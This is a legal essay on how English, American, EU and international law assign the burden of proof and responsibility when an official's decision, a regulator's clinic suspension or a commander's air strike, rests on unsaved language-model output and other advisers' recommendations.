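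The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* compares a model's explanations to this kind of pretext, since a model's stated reason may differ from whatever produced its answer. It also argues that an agency cannot know whether a model's answer reflects a factor that Congress ruled out, such as racial prejudice absorbed from social media posts, and so the agency cannot know whether it has relied on that factor itself. Human advisers absorb prejudices too, but the article argues that courts tolerate this in people because there is no alternative, and because oaths, whistleblower protections and transparency laws keep officials somewhat honest. This is a fair argument for caution in choosing a tool, but it does not help a judge decide whether a particular suspension was improperly influenced. Taken literally, it would also rule out every use of a model trained on the internet.

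### What an English court sees

In England, a claimant challenging a public body's decision usually gets no order for disclosure of documents and no chance to cross-examine anyone. Lord Sales, a serving justice of the UK Supreme Court, explained in *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers, that the courts rely instead on the duty of candour. The public body must give the court a full account of the relevant facts and its reasoning for the decision, including whatever harms its own case.

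The Public Law Project (2019), a legal charity, quotes the best-known description of the duty of candour, from a 1986 case about a student grant. The parties must play with "all the cards face upwards on the table", and most of the cards start in the authority's hands. According to a list of principles in Local Government Lawyer, the authority should produce the document itself rather than its own summary. The Court of Appeal held in *Citizens UK, Regina (on The Application of) v Secretary of State* (2018) that leaving something out can amount to misleading the court. In that case, the Home Office had given inadequate reasons for refusing to bring unaccompanied children from Calais to Britain, and then failed in its duty of candour when a charity sued.

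In principle, this gives the clinic more than it would get in the United States. The regulator would have to disclose the model's output and tell the court that the inspector had used the same model for drafting, if its lawyers knew. But the duty is "self-policing" and works only if somebody inside the organisation asks the right people. Because nobody had told him otherwise, the chief constable in Birmingham told MPs that his force did not use AI.

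A duty of candour cannot recover an unsaved session with a model, and the bill known as the Hillsborough Law would not change that. Lawless (2026) reports in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* that the House of Commons passed the bill in July 2026. It would impose a statutory duty of candour on officials dealing with inquiries, inquests and similar investigations, and make failing to uphold that duty an offence. An inspector who honestly cannot remember which words came from the model would commit no offence by saying so.

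English courts are suspicious of reasons that appear only after a challenge, but they apply a less strict rule than Chenery. Lord Sales explained that a body required to give reasons when it makes a decision cannot ordinarily change or expand them later, especially without support in a record from the time. If the body was not required to give reasons and gave none, a court may accept a later explanation. He thought courts should be somewhat more willing to accept one for automated systems, which may not be able to give reasons on the spot. But he thought they should take particular care where the accountable official cannot personally explain the result.

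### Evidence from the clock

Australian judges have found a way to test, without relying on an official's account, whether the official considered a case. Pasquale traces the duty behind this test to Tickner v Chapman, a 1995 dispute over a bridge and a site sacred to Aboriginal women. The statute required the minister to consider the public's submissions, and he had relied on a summary. Justice Kiefel held that this was not enough, because the minister "would not then be considering the representations, but someone else's view of ...".

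In Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection (2017), the court worked out that the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on a file of more than 700 pages before cancelling two men's visas. It concluded, without needing to know what he had thought, that he could not have given the cases proper consideration.

A Nevada referee who signed rulings every five minutes could likewise be accused of not reading the transcripts if each took an hour to read. Comparing these times can show that an official did not consider the material, but it cannot show which document persuaded an official who did read it, as the head of the clinic's regulator did. Pasquale also discusses "thoughtfulness audits", random checks on whether officials are really thinking, and reports the legal scholar Adam Samaha's doubts about them. Somebody would have to define rubber-stamping and pay for the checks,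 and the courts that want them often have no power to set them up.

### What Lord Sales would change

Lord Sales argued that judicial review needs to adapt when officials use automated systems. He would have courts hear more expert evidence, and sometimes cross-examination, about how a system works. Where a developer's code is commercially sensitive, the parties' lawyers and experts could see it in confidence. He would start the duty of candour before the claimant files a case, because a claimant who knows nothing about the system cannot show that the case is even arguable. He would also have courts extend the usual three-month limit for bringing a claim more readily.

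His most important suggestion was that, where there are signs of a systemic fault, the court could shift the burden of proof to the public authority, which would have to explain how its system operates and what results it has produced beyond the single case. The authority has the information, so it is best placed to help. He compared this with a challenge to a development on Abaco in the Bahamas, where campaigners said that an order to put up money for the other side's legal costs would end their case. They failed to prove this because they did not reveal who was funding them. He added that a court may draw an adverse inference when a party could call a witness to explain something but does not.

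This reasoning fits a benefits agency whose program has decided thousands of claims. It fits the clinic's case less well, because the regulator never kept the missing information. The inspector is willing to testify, so the court cannot infer anything from a witness's silence. The suspension is also not part of a pattern unless the regulator has closed other clinics after reports drafted in the same way.

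One passage of the lecture would help the clinic more. Lord Sales said that using an automated system could be lawful where the human decision-maker "can show" meaningful oversight, the authority and competence to change the result, and consideration of all the relevant data. If courts applied those words literally, the head would have to prove that she had really reviewed the model's recommendation. But Lord Sales was speaking in a lecture, and no English court has yet laid down such a rule. In an earlier lecture, *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025), Sales also warned that officials using an opaque system may be unable to explain a decision well enough to meet the duty of candour.

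### Does explaining the system explain the decision?

EU law instead gives the affected person a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice's second credit-agency ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), set out what that explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. She was entitled to a concise and intelligible account, so a complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the outcome. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to a court or regulator, which would decide what she could see.

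If the clinic could get an equally good explanation of the model, it might learn that the model would have recommended no action without the inspector's note about an unlocked cupboard. Whether the head would then have kept the clinic open still depends on how many recommendations she required. An explanation of the software shows how the data led to the advice, but not how the advice led to the head's decision.

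The right also applies only to automated decisions, which since the SCHUFA ruling include a score on which somebody else "draws strongly". A person who received a human decision may therefore have to prove that the official relied heavily on the score before getting an explanation of it. *Decision making machines* (Lewin and Clapp, 2026), written for public lawyers, sets out the new British safeguards, which include rights to information, to make representations, to human intervention and to contest the decision. They too apply only to automated decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

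Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to what the clinic needs. It covers people seriously affected by a decision that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems, even if a human made the decision. The organisation must explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision. That wording covers how the advice was used in the decision. But the organisation supplies the explanation, and the head of the regulator could truthfully reply that the model made one of three recommendations and she considered them all. The clinic would still not know how much the model's recommendation influenced her. The Act also leaves the licensing of clinics off its list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as public benefits, credit and hiring.

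### Who loses when nobody can prove influence?

To compare how the law allocates this risk, suppose the clinic's owner had criticised the regulator in a local newspaper. The clinic alleges that the inspector told the model that the owner was a troublemaker and the clinic should close, and that the model then raised a mild concern to "danger". A regulator cannot lawfully suspend a licence to punish criticism. In one version of the facts, the clinic has only its suspicion. In the other, a colleague saw the inspector type the remark but did not see the model's output.

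**The claimant has to prove what shaped the decision.** This is the ordinary rule in judicial review, and the duty of candour does not reverse it. Litigation Letter, a legal newsletter, reports a Privy Council ruling that the candour cases do not require a defendant to prove matters that the claimant had to prove and could prove. The clinic loses if it has only a suspicion, and even with the colleague's evidence it has to persuade the judge that the remark probably changed the report and that the report probably changed the decision. A claimant succeeded this way in the humanities grants case, but there the emails and the prompts had survived.

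Under some statutes, the claimant does not have to show what shaped the decision. In England, a health provider can appeal to a tribunal against a suspension by the Care Quality Commission, the national regulator. The tribunal decides the matter afresh, and the regulator has to justify the suspension. If the clinic was safe, it can win without the tribunal examining what influenced the regulator's decision.

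**The burden of proof shifts to the decision-maker after an initial showing.** Fred Doyle, an Ohio schoolteacher, told a radio station about his school's new dress code for teachers. He had also made obscene gestures at pupils. The school board declined to renew his contract and gave both incidents as reasons. In Mt. Healthy v. Doyle (1977), the US Supreme Court held that Doyle first had to show that his protected speech, the call to the station, was a "motivating factor". The board then had to prove that it would have made the same decision without the call. The Court did not want protected speech to save the job of a teacher whom the board would have let go anyway.

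American courts have since applied this test to other official retaliation for speech, so a clinic there could use it directly. The missing session would weaken the clinic's case at the first step, because the colleague can prove the remark but not its effect. If the judge was willing to infer an effect, the regulator would have to prove that the head would have suspended the licence anyway. That would be hard to do, because the lawyer and the model had both taken their facts from the inspector's report.

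**Prosecutors must prove that their evidence has an independent source.** American prosecutors can compel a witness to testify by granting immunity, which stops them from using the testimony against the witness. They may still prosecute the witness on other evidence. In Kastigar v. United States (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors who do so must prove that all their evidence came from a source wholly independent of the compelled testimony, and that the defendant does not have to show that they used the testimony.

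Oliver North's case shows how heavy that burden can be. North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity in July 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran and the use of the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua, while millions watched on television. The prosecutors expected the problem, so they avoided the broadcasts and deposited the evidence they already had with the court under seal. A jury convicted North on three counts in 1989. The following year the federal appeals court in Washington set the convictions aside because many of the trial witnesses had seen or read his testimony. The trial judge had to establish, witness by witness and if necessary line by line, that North's testimony had not shaped what they said. At the new hearing North's former superior, Robert McFarlane, said that it had influenced his own testimony, and in September 1991 the prosecution dropped the case.

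Like the inspector, the witnesses in that case had experienced the events themselves, had then absorbed someone else's account, and could not reliably separate the two. The appeals court resolved that uncertainty against the government. A court that took the same approach to the clinic would disregard all three recommendations and ask what the regulator could prove from photographs, temperature logs or notes made during the visit. Since the patients had not been in danger, such evidence, if honest, would probably not justify the suspension.

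**A real possibility of bias is enough.** In Porter v Magill (2001), the House of Lords asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias. Someone who meets this test does not have to show that bias affected the decision. The case concerned Westminster Council's sale of homes to win votes. The councillors complained that the auditor who found against them had announced his provisional views at a press conference, but they lost on that point.

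An older English case applied this idea to an adviser. In R v Sussex Justices (1924), magistrates convicted a motorist, McCarthy, of dangerous driving after a collision. Their clerk, who advised them on the law, belonged to a law firm acting against McCarthy in a lawsuit over the collision. He left the courtroom with the magistrates when they went to consider their verdict. They said they had not consulted him, and the reviewing court accepted that he had carefully avoided mentioning the case. It quashed the conviction anyway, because the public had to be able to see that justice was being done.

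This is the most useful English authority for the clinic because the court acted even though the evidence suggested that the adviser had no influence. To rely on it, the clinic would probably need the colleague's testimony, because a fair-minded observer who knew only that the inspector had drafted with a language model would not see a possibility of bias against this owner. The regulator would also argue that the inspector investigated but did not decide, and that courts expect less detachment from investigators. The clinic's best answer would be that the head added no facts of her own.

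**An organization can be liable for its adviser's hidden motive.** In Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), two supervisors resented a technician's absences for Army Reserve duty and made complaints about him. A personnel executive who did not share their hostility dismissed him, relying partly on those complaints. The US Supreme Court held that the hospital was liable if the supervisors acted out of hostility to his service, intended to cause his dismissal and helped to bring it about. An independent investigation would not automatically clear the employer, but it would if it led to dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased complaints.

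The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in Royal Mail v Jhuti (2019). Kam Jhuti had reported suspected rule-breaking, and her line manager responded by building a false case that her work was poor. The manager who dismissed her believed that case in good faith. The court held that the real reason for the dismissal was the whistleblowing, because someone above Jhuti in the organisation had hidden that reason behind an invented one.

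Both rulings remove the defence that the person who signed was honest, which would matter a great deal for the head of the regulator. The clinic would still have to prove what the inspector intended, and Staub also requires a causal link to the decision. Neither ruling would help the clinic against a plain software error, because a model that exaggerates a hygiene problem has no motive that a court could attribute to anyone. A court would also have to extend Jhuti somewhat to apply it here, because the inspector is not above the clinic in a hierarchy.

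Even a claimant who proves an unlawful act may get no remedy if the result would have been the same without it. Section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 requires the English High Court to refuse relief if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the conduct complained of, except in cases of exceptional public interest. In practice the public body has to persuade the court that the outcome would not have been substantially different. American courts also disregard harmless errors in agency decisions, but in Shinseki v. Sanders (2009) the Supreme Court said that the challenger normally has to show that the error was harmful.

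The regulator would point to the lawyer's and the model's recommendations, but these help it only if they did not rest on the inspector's report. If an English regulator could not say how much of that advice was independent of the report, it would struggle to show that the same outcome was highly likely. Under the American allocation, that uncertainty would count against the clinic.

| Rule | Where the rule comes from | The clinic has only a suspicion | A colleague saw the remark |
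|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant proves influence | Ordinary judicial review | Clinic loses | Clinic wins only if the judge infers that the remark changed the report and the decision |
| Mt. Healthy | US free-speech claims against public bodies | Clinic loses at the first step | If the judge infers that the remark was a motivating factor, clinic probably wins |
| Kastigar and North | US criminal procedure | Clinic loses, unless the unsaved session itself counts as a taint | Clinic wins unless the regulator has separate evidence of danger |
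| Porter v Magill | English public law on bias | Clinic loses | Clinic has a good case, weakened by the inspector's limited role |
| Staub and Jhuti | US and UK employment law | Clinic loses | Clinic wins if it proves the inspector's motive and its effect |
| Section 31(2A) | Remedies in English judicial review | Court never reaches it | Regulator probably cannot use it to save the suspension |

The ordinary burden of proof, Porter v Magill and section 31(2A) already apply to English public decisions. Mt. Healthy applies to American officials who punish speech, but extending it to a program's undisclosed influence in general would be new. Kastigar concerns the constitutional right against self-incrimination, Staub a statute that protects reservists, and Jhuti a statute that protects whistleblowers. A judge reviewing a licence could borrow the reasoning in these cases but would not have to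 follow it.

### Should the regulator lose because it kept nothing?

In every row of the table, the clinic loses or never gets a case started if it has only a suspicion. A regulator that saves no sessions therefore does better in court than one that saves them all, because only saved sessions can be used against it.

Courts have long drawn inferences against people who withhold evidence. In Armory v Delamirie (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel in its setting and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to give them back. Because the goldsmith would not produce the jewel, the judge told the jury to value it as one of the finest quality. But the goldsmith still had the stones or knew where they had gone. Modern American rules on lost electronic records apply only if a party should have expected a lawsuit, and they reserve the harshest penalties for a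 party that meant to deprive the other side of the records. The clinic's regulator did not mean to deprive anyone of records and may have had no reason to expect a lawsuit.

A rule that the regulator loses whenever the record of a language model session is missing would go too far the other way. Staff use language models constantly, so any disappointed applicant could allege that one had changed the outcome. Lewin and Clapp already expect "the AI fishing expedition", in which people use information requests to look for something to complain about.

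A court could build a narrower rule from existing law. The clinic would first have to show that the finding against it passed through an unsaved session and that the other advisers relied on that finding. It could show this without knowing what the session contained, and the regulator's duty of candour should supply most of the evidence. The regulator would then have to support the finding with evidence that did not pass through the model. The requirement for an independent source comes from Kastigar, and placing the burden on the party in control of the system follows Lord Sales.

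The objection from North's case is that such a burden can be impossible to meet, and in that case it ended the prosecution. An administrative court can do something less drastic and order the regulator to decide again after a new inspection. If the judge fears that the clinic may be dangerous, English and American courts can leave the suspension in force in the meantime. A regulator that lost would then have to do roughly the day's work that a second inspector would have done in the first place.

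## What does the law of war ask of a commander who acts on advice?

A commander's main duties under the law of war apply before an attack, because an air strike can't be reversed. The clinic's suspension is different, since a judge who doubts it can tell the regulator to decide again. If an attack goes wrong, the State, individual officers and their advisers may all have to answer for it, each under a different test.

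Suppose a commander has authority to approve air strikes. A targeting officer, a legal adviser and a decision-support system all recommend attacking a warehouse that the target database lists as an ammunition store. The commander has two days to decide and approves the attack. But the database entry is six years old. The enemy left the warehouse long ago, and the attack kills 30 people from displaced families living there. The targeting officer and the system both took the classification from the database, and the legal adviser relied on the targeting officer's file. Nobody kept the system's output, and the commander cannot say how much it influenced him.

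### The State answers for its forces

The commander's State is responsible for the attack, whichever adviser was wrong. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty containing the main modern rules on attacks, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do. A Hague Convention of 1907 has the same rule. In 2005 the International Court of Justice treated that rule as customary law, which also binds States outside the Protocol, such as the United States. In that case the court held Uganda responsible for its soldiers' conduct in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whether or not they had exceeded their orders, and in 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million.

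Software does not change this, because a decision-support system is equipment the armed forces chose to use. The State can no more attribute part of the attack to the program than to a faulty map.

For the claim to succeed, the attack must be attributable to the State and must also have broken a rule. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake does so. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis of the Minab strike, describes the duty to attack only military targets as objective, so hitting a civilian building breaks it whatever the attacker believed. It also says the United States treats a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military as enough. On the objective view, the State broke the law by destroying the warehouse, and the advice is irrelevant. On the American view, somebody has to examine whether the belief was reasonable, which depends partly on the advice.

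A state can be liable even if nobody identifies the individual who erred. In 2004 an arbitral commission held Eritrea liable for failing to take feasible precautions when its aircraft bombed the area around a school in Ethiopia, though the commission did not establish exactly how the error arose.

The families may gain little from this. Traditionally only their own State can bring the claim, and that State may have no court that can hear it. The families could sue in the attacking State's courts, but many countries restrict such lawsuits. The US statute that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat.

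### "Those who plan or decide upon an attack"

To protect civilians, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places three duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Anyone who can call off an attack must also do so once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Most States regard the core of Article 57 as customary law.

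The duties in Article 57 apply to those who "plan" an attack, including staff who have no power to approve it. Switzerland at first accepted these duties only for commanders of battalions and larger units, but withdrew that limit in 2005. In the warehouse case, the targeting officer proposed the target and prepared the file, so Article 57 applies to the officer as well as the commander. In administrative law, by contrast, the inspector who advised on the clinic has no comparable legal duty to the people the decision affects.

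The duties of staff matter more as software enters the earlier stages of targeting. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives, developing a target list, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it may have begun in the first or second. They warn that relying on software output early on may make it harder to see how a decision to attack came about.

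Article 57's specific duties apply less clearly to an analyst who maintains the database and never works on a particular attack. But the article also contains a broader duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, which Just Security reads as applying continuously through planning and execution. A force that lets its target list go out of date arguably breaches that duty before anyone proposes an attack.

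"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. Soldiers under fire from a building may only be able to look at it through binoculars. The warehouse commander had two days, and if he also had a drone to send over the site, it would be hard to argue that he did everything feasible by reading a file. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, similarly distinguish deliberate targeting, where staff prepare attacks in advance, from dynamic targeting, where they respond to something that has just appeared. The same rules apply to both, but deliberate targeting allows much more time.

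Software can reduce the time available to verify each target by producing more targets than people can check. Suppose a system nominates 100 targets a day and each takes two hours to verify properly. The force needs 200 hours of checking a day, or 25 officers on eight-hour shifts. If it has five officers, they can spend 24 minutes on each target.

The force could argue that 24 minutes was all that was feasible, because feasibility includes military considerations and a slower pace would let the enemy move its weapons. But the people who set the pace and the staffing were also planning attacks, and they could have nominated fewer targets or assigned more officers. This reply seems convincing for a fixed building that nobody needs to hit today, but weaker for a missile launcher that will be gone in ten minutes. Courts have not settled how far a force may rely on a shortage of time it created.

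If it is doubtful whether a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a home or a school, is making an effective contribution to military action, Article 52 of the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is not. The presumption applies only where there is doubt, and a commander who receives three matching recommendations can easily stop doubting when doubt is still warranted.

### The reasonable commander

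In October 1944, General Lothar Rendulic was retreating with a German army through Finnmark, in northern Norway. He expected the Soviet army to pursue him, so he ordered his troops to evacuate the population and destroy housing and anything else that might help the enemy. The Soviet army did not pursue him. In 1948, in the Hostages case, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction may have been unnecessary, but they had to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". They convicted him of other crimes, including the killing of hostages.

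Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule. It protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but sincerity alone is not a defence. The tribunal said a faulty conclusion was not criminal if the commander had reached it after considering "all the factors and existing possibilities". A later judgment made the objective part of the rule clearer. It concerned Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces that shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. Trabucco and Larsen recount that the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal decided whether an attack was disproportionate by considering what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", would have expected from it, regardless of what the actual attacker expected.

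The warehouse commander would say that he did what the law asks. A trained officer, a lawyer and a system that his force had tested all recommended the attack, and nothing in the file suggested that families were there. Armies have staffs because commanders cannot verify everything themselves. If he had rejected the recommendation on a hunch and the warehouse had held ammunition, his superiors would have asked him to explain.

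The weakness of this defence is that the sources of the recommendations were also information available to him. By asking two questions, he could have learned that the officer and the software had both used the database and that nobody had looked at the site for six years. In observations on its report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, reads the law as requiring commanders and planners to assess information from all available sources. It concludes that relying solely on one system's output to classify a target is unlikely to be enough. A commander who follows both an officer's recommendation and a system's still has only one source if both rest on the same database entry.

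With two days and a fixed target, a reasonable commander would probably have asked for a recent image of the warehouse. With four minutes and a report of rockets being loaded, relying on matching recommendations could be reasonable even if they turned out to share a source. In cases between these, much depends on what the commander knew about the system. He can hardly judge how much weight to give its agreement if nobody has told him how often its classifications are out of date. For this reason, Trabucco and Larsen recommend giving Danish commanders information about a system's training, testing and risks. If a commander never receives this information, he is less to blame and more of the responsibility falls on the people who issued him the system.

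Better software may also make the standard stricter. If a program can compare every entry in a target database with last week's satellite images, an attacker who does not run it will find it harder to claim that verification was not feasible. Trabucco and Larsen expect commanders to face growing demands for certainty and worry that this could make them too cautious and slow. Some extra delay seems a minor problem for a force attacking fixed targets from a distance, but it could matter much more to troops under fire and waiting for support.

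Under the reasonable commander test, a commander is judged by what a reasonable person would have concluded from the available information. Which recommendation persuaded this particular commander is largely irrelevant, so the test can be applied without tracing the advisers' influence. But applying it does require knowing what information was available. The commander had a warning if the lost output included the date of the entry or a low confidence score, but not if it contained only the word "ammunition". The missing record could therefore have contained evidence against him or evidence that would clear him.

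### Why the lawyer's approval does not move the duty

Article 82 of the Protocol requires States to give commanders access to military lawyers when necessary. These lawyers advise on how to apply the law of war and how to instruct the troops in it, according to the treaty text quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict* (2021). Article 82 does not give them the power to approve or forbid an attack. A State may require a lawyer's agreement before any strike, but international law does not.

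A lawyer's approval therefore does not change the commander's duties. Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide, and a lawyer who answers a legal question normally does neither. ICRC guidance states that legal advisers do not replace commanders, who remain responsible for the decision. If approval did transfer the duties, a commander could avoid them by finding a compliant lawyer. The lawyer would then have a duty to verify the target without the means to do so, since lawyers cannot order reconnaissance flights.

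Legal approval is also only as reliable as the facts it rests on. The lawyer in the warehouse case correctly advised that an ammunition store is a lawful target. Just Security's Minab analysis observes that a legal review based on an outdated classification would not have revealed the error. Like the clinic's lawyer, a military lawyer may give sound advice that adds nothing to the evidence about the target.

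A lawyer's approval is still evidence that the commander took the law seriously. On a difficult question, such as whether expected civilian harm is excessive, following careful advice also helps to show that he acted reasonably. A lawyer who helps to select targets or redesign an attack has begun to plan it, and Article 57 then applies to the lawyer as well.

### When a mistaken attack is a crime

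A State can break the law of war without anyone committing a crime. Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge for a crime, unless the Statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge of a circumstance means awareness that it exists.

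Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts excludes criminal responsibility if it means the accused lacked the required mental element. The warehouse commander believed he was attacking ammunition, so he did not intend to attack civilians. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, although judges are less likely to believe that someone made an absurd one. A mistake about whether the law makes something a crime is normally no excuse. A commander who knows that families are living in a warehouse full of ammunition cannot escape liability just by showing that his lawyer wrongly told him their deaths did not matter.

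The difficult case is a commander who suspects, correctly, that civilians are present. Suppose he thinks there is a one in five chance that families are in the building, and he attacks without checking. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, and courts have disagreed about whether it is enough to convict.

Under Additional Protocol I, certain attacks on civilians are punishable when committed "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary interprets that word as including recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and the trial judges in the Galić case adopted this interpretation in 2003. An early ICC decision also treated a form of conscious risk-taking as sufficient. Other ICC judges rejected that view in 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, because of the words "will occur" in the court's statute. In 2014, in the case of the militia leader Thomas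 Lubanga, the ICC's appeal judges required virtual certainty that the consequence would follow, which is far more than one chance in five.

Supporters of the wider reading point out that Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", and that the Statute was meant to punish violations already defined elsewhere. They also argue that, under the narrow reading, a commander benefits from not looking. Supporters of the narrow reading rely on the word "intentionally" in Article 8 and on Article 22, which requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Under the ICC's current case law, a prosecutor there could not safely rely on recklessness for this crime. National courts may apply a wider definition.

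The importance of the missing output depends on the legal test. If recklessness is enough, a warning on the screen that the entry was six years old could be central evidence, because it would help to show that the commander knew of the risk. If the prosecution must prove that he knew the occupants were civilians, that warning would not be enough. A recent image showing children in the yard would be stronger evidence, but if the software displayed one and nobody kept it, the case may fail.

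### Can an adviser be guilty?

The Hostages trial also produced an early ruling on staff officers. Hermann Foertsch, chief of staff to the German commanders in south-eastern Europe, knew about the unlawful killings of hostages. The tribunal held that this knowledge was not enough to convict him, and acquitted him because he had no authority to command troops and the prosecution had not proved that he ordered, abetted or took a consenting part in the crimes. In another Nuremberg trial the same year, the High Command case, the judges held that a staff officer commits a crime if he turns a criminal idea into a military order or makes sure that such an order reaches the units that will carry it out.

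Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person is guilty of assisting a crime if they help "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's rule, the adviser only had to know that the help would assist the crime, but the help also had to have a substantial effect. Neither rule covers a targeting officer who honestly passes on an old database entry. The commander lacks intent, so there is no crime to assist, and the officer lacks intent too.

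If the officer knew about the families, wanted them dead, and told the commander that the warehouse held ammunition, the commander would be innocent, but the officer could be convicted. Article 25 also covers committing a crime "through another person", even if that other person is not guilty.

Untraceable influence weakens a prosecution most here, because to convict the officer, a court has to find that the lie contributed to the attack. If the software independently displayed the same false classification, the defence can argue that the commander relied on the screen and ignored the officer. The prosecution might answer that the commander would not have approved the attack without all three recommendations, but it would have to prove that. An attempt charge could avoid part of the problem, since an attempt does not have to succeed, but the prosecution would still have to prove what the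 officer intended.

Someone who supplied or configured the system is even harder to convict. A developer who knows that a program sometimes misclassifies buildings is not acting for the purpose of helping anyone attack civilians. Blanchard and Bruun identify the "many hands" problem in autonomous weapons, whose behaviour reflects choices that many people made during design, development and use. They expect similar difficulties with decision support. Criminal law is poorly suited to this problem because courts judge each person on their own conduct and state of mind, and cannot combine several people's small acts of carelessness to establish one person's intent.

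### Command responsibility and its two tests

A commander can also be guilty because of what subordinates did. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets out the elements for military commanders:

1. Forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime that the court can try.
2. They did so as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
3. The commander knew that they were committing or about to commit such crimes or, owing to the circumstances at the time, "should have known".
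4. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in their power to prevent or punish the crimes, or to report them to the competent authorities.

A civilian superior, such as a defence minister, is liable under a narrower test. The superior must have known, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated", that subordinates were committing or about to commit such crimes, and the crimes must have concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control.

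Commentators sometimes confuse the two tests. Just Security states that a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded information about it, which is the Statute's test for civilian superiors. The difference could decide a case in which several reports of deliberate attacks on civilians reached a commander's headquarters and he never read them. A court could find that he should have known of the attacks, but he did not consciously disregard information he had never seen.

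Using the correct test would probably not change Just Security's conclusion that command responsibility is unlikely to apply to a strike based on outdated intelligence. Article 28 makes a commander liable for crimes by subordinates, and its "should have known" standard lowers the mental element only for the commander. If everybody in the chain honestly believed that the target was military, no subordinate committed the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, so the commander is not liable under this article.

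Software is hard to treat as the subordinate. The ICC can try only natural persons, so a program cannot commit a crime within the court's jurisdiction. A program has no intent in the legal sense, and a commander cannot punish it or hand it over for prosecution. A commander can switch it off, retrain its users or stop acting on its output, but those are precautions in using equipment, which Article 57 already covers. The people who run the system may be subordinates if they serve under the commander, but a contractor's engineers may not be if the commander has no effective control over them.

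Extending the doctrine to treat a system as a subordinate would make a commander criminally liable for failing to restrain a program that he should have known was unreliable. That amounts to a new crime of negligent attack. There are good arguments for creating such a crime, but legislators would have to do it openly, since judges could not do it by interpreting the word "forces".

### Dereliction of duty

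Military law can punish carelessness that does not amount to a war crime. Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice makes dereliction of duty an offence. The prosecution must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. Neglect here means failing to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken.

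Just Security considers this a more realistic basis for charges over Minab than the Rome Statute, because prosecutors would not have to prove intent to hit a school. It also fits the warehouse case. If a regulation required the targeting officer to check the date of every entry, and the officer did not, the offence is complete even if the commander never read the file. The dereliction is the failure to check, so a court can convict without deciding whether that failure influenced the attack. The court would have to examine whether it led to the deaths only if the prosecution sought the higher maximum penalty for neglect that results in death, which is 18 months' confinement instead of three.

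The charge depends on finding a person who held the duty. If the regulation requires only that "target data shall be current", and an intelligence agency, a regional headquarters and the strike cell each thought another was updating the data, a prosecutor may be unable to show that any individual was derelict. Allocating duties clearly before an attack would help more in that situation than perfect records of who influenced whom.

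Article 92 also applies mainly to people in uniform, so it usually does not cover a civilian intelligence analyst or a software contractor, although an employer may be able to dismiss them. Its penalties are small compared with 30 deaths. Families may reasonably feel that a few months' confinement for neglecting a database does not reflect their loss, even though the charge does describe what the officer did.

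### Would the Geneva rules cover advice?

States have been discussing rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026, a conference of its parties gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an international instrument, but did not give them a mandate to negotiate a treaty (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the States that opposed a treaty mandate. The experts will draft the text before the parties decide whether it will be binding.

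The experts start from elements they adopted in September. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". On an ordinary reading, this leaves out a system that recommends a target to a commander who then orders the attack, because the commander's decision is an intervention. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reached the same conclusion about the definition in an earlier draft.

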